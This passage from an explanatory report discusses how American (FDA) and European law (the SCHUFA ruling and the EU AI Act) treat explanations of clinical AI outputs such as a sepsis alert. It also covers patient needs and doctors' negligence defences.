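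A decision can still count as automated when a person is involved. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender draws strongly on it. If ward staff gave antibiotics to every patient with a score above 35 without assessing them, a patient could argue that the score was effectively the decision. That argument would be much weaker if a doctor examined the woman and made an independent decision.

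### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds rules for high-risk systems, which Ankolekar expects to include many medical AI products. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organizations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and disregard that output when necessary.

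A rationale could help satisfy both articles, but neither requires a written reason for every output. Good instructions and validation results might help more. A misleading rationale could make compliance harder, for example by hiding the effect of the culture order.

Article 86 gives some people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers only uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage but not medical devices as such, so it probably does not cover the sepsis alert. Ankolekar describes the Act more broadly, as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of medical recommendations in general. Where Article 86 does apply, a hospital might comply by accurately describing how staff used the system and why they made the decision, without explaining the model's computation.

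Most of these obligations are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. Until August 2028, a European hospital's duties regarding a sepsis alert therefore come mainly from other laws.

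### Can one text pass and fail?

The suggestion about a lingering infection provides a test of whether American law requires reasons a doctor can review, while the European ruling requires the reasons that produced the result. The table is based on the assumption that the culture order was the main influence. The European column is also based on the assumption that the system made the decision without a doctor.

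| What the software provides | American Criterion 4 | European ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reasons only | Probably fails, with no information on inputs or validation | Fails, because it leaves out the culture order |
| Medical reasons, sources, a list of inputs and validation results | Could pass | Probably fails, because it misstates how the system used her data |
| A statement that the culture order was the main influence, with the other data used | Probably fails without information on validation | Could pass |

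A text can therefore pass either test and fail the other. The tests overlap somewhat, because the FDA also expects doctors to be able to see the key variables. If the agency learned that the culture order had driven the suggestion, it could object to the text in the second row. But the FDA would accept much of the other information as a basis for review, whereas the Court requires an account of what happened to one person's data.

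Failing the two tests also has different consequences. Software that fails Criterion 4 is a device and may need FDA clearance or approval. An organization that fails the European test has violated a person's right to information and must provide a better explanation.

Neither rule includes a standard method for checking faithfulness. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert proposed giving the customer other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A court-appointed expert could run ablation tests on a clinical LLM under the same procedure, but the judgment does not require this.

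### What patients want to know

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that a good explanation depends on what puzzles the person asking. If a patient wants to know how certain her diagnosis is, the doctor needs to describe the model's accuracy and explain the decision to follow its advice. If she asks why it is not the diagnosis she expected, the doctor needs to compare the two. If she suspects a mistake, she may need information about commercial interests or bias, or a second opinion.

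Ploug and Holm say that current methods mostly explain how a system works in general rather than why it gave a particular output, but developers commonly use LIME and SHAP to explain outputs for individual patients. Their broader point still holds, because a list of contributions to the woman's score would not tell her why her doctor suspects sepsis rather than an ordinary reaction to surgery. An LLM can easily write a comparison of those two possibilities, and a doctor can check it against the medical evidence even if it does not describe the model.

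Patients can also notice errors that a doctor might miss. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who learns that a system relies on a test she knows she never had. She can catch the error only if the explanation accurately lists the data the system used.

Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and what alternatives they have. None of these requires explaining how the model computed its output. Developers could then test whether patients understood this information. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information, so more technical detail may not help.

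The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot fully exercise their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. Ploug and Holm think that explanations from current methods rarely affect a patient's grounds for contesting a diagnosis. Each view is reasonable in its own setting. Another doctor can re-examine a patient without knowing anything about the model, but a phone customer rejected by a secret scoring rule cannot get a second opinion on that rule. A patient whom a model ranks too low to get a dialysis machine is more like the phone customer, because she needs to know the rule to challenge it.

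### Defending a decision without an explanation

Doctors also have to defend their decisions if a patient sues. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* describes the concern that doctors may be liable for a black-box model's mistakes, but cannot easily justify overruling it without knowing its reasons. The review supports those who doubt that explanations are necessary. They argue that a model's output is one part of a wider assessment, that a good decision can still have a bad outcome, and that doctors rely on MRI scans without being able to explain how the machines work.

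The argument works well for the woman on the ward because her doctor can defend starting treatment with findings from the examination and tests. The comparison with MRI is weaker if the doctor has only the score, because the doctor's own order for a culture raises the score but would not change a scan.

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* applies the English tests for negligence. Under *Bolam*, a doctor must act in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion would accept, and under *Bolitho* that opinion must withstand logical scrutiny. The article argues that relying on AI can meet these tests if regulators have approved the system, the institution has endorsed it and its operation is transparent. Better average accuracy does not by itself oblige a doctor to use the system, and she is not liable just because she declined to follow its prediction.

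A system can be transparent in its operation without giving a faithful reason for every output. A doctor could defend relying on a kidney injury forecast by citing its validation and known limitations. If she relied on a written rationale instead, a court might ask why she believed it, and a hospital that had never tested whether such rationales were faithful would have little evidence to give her.
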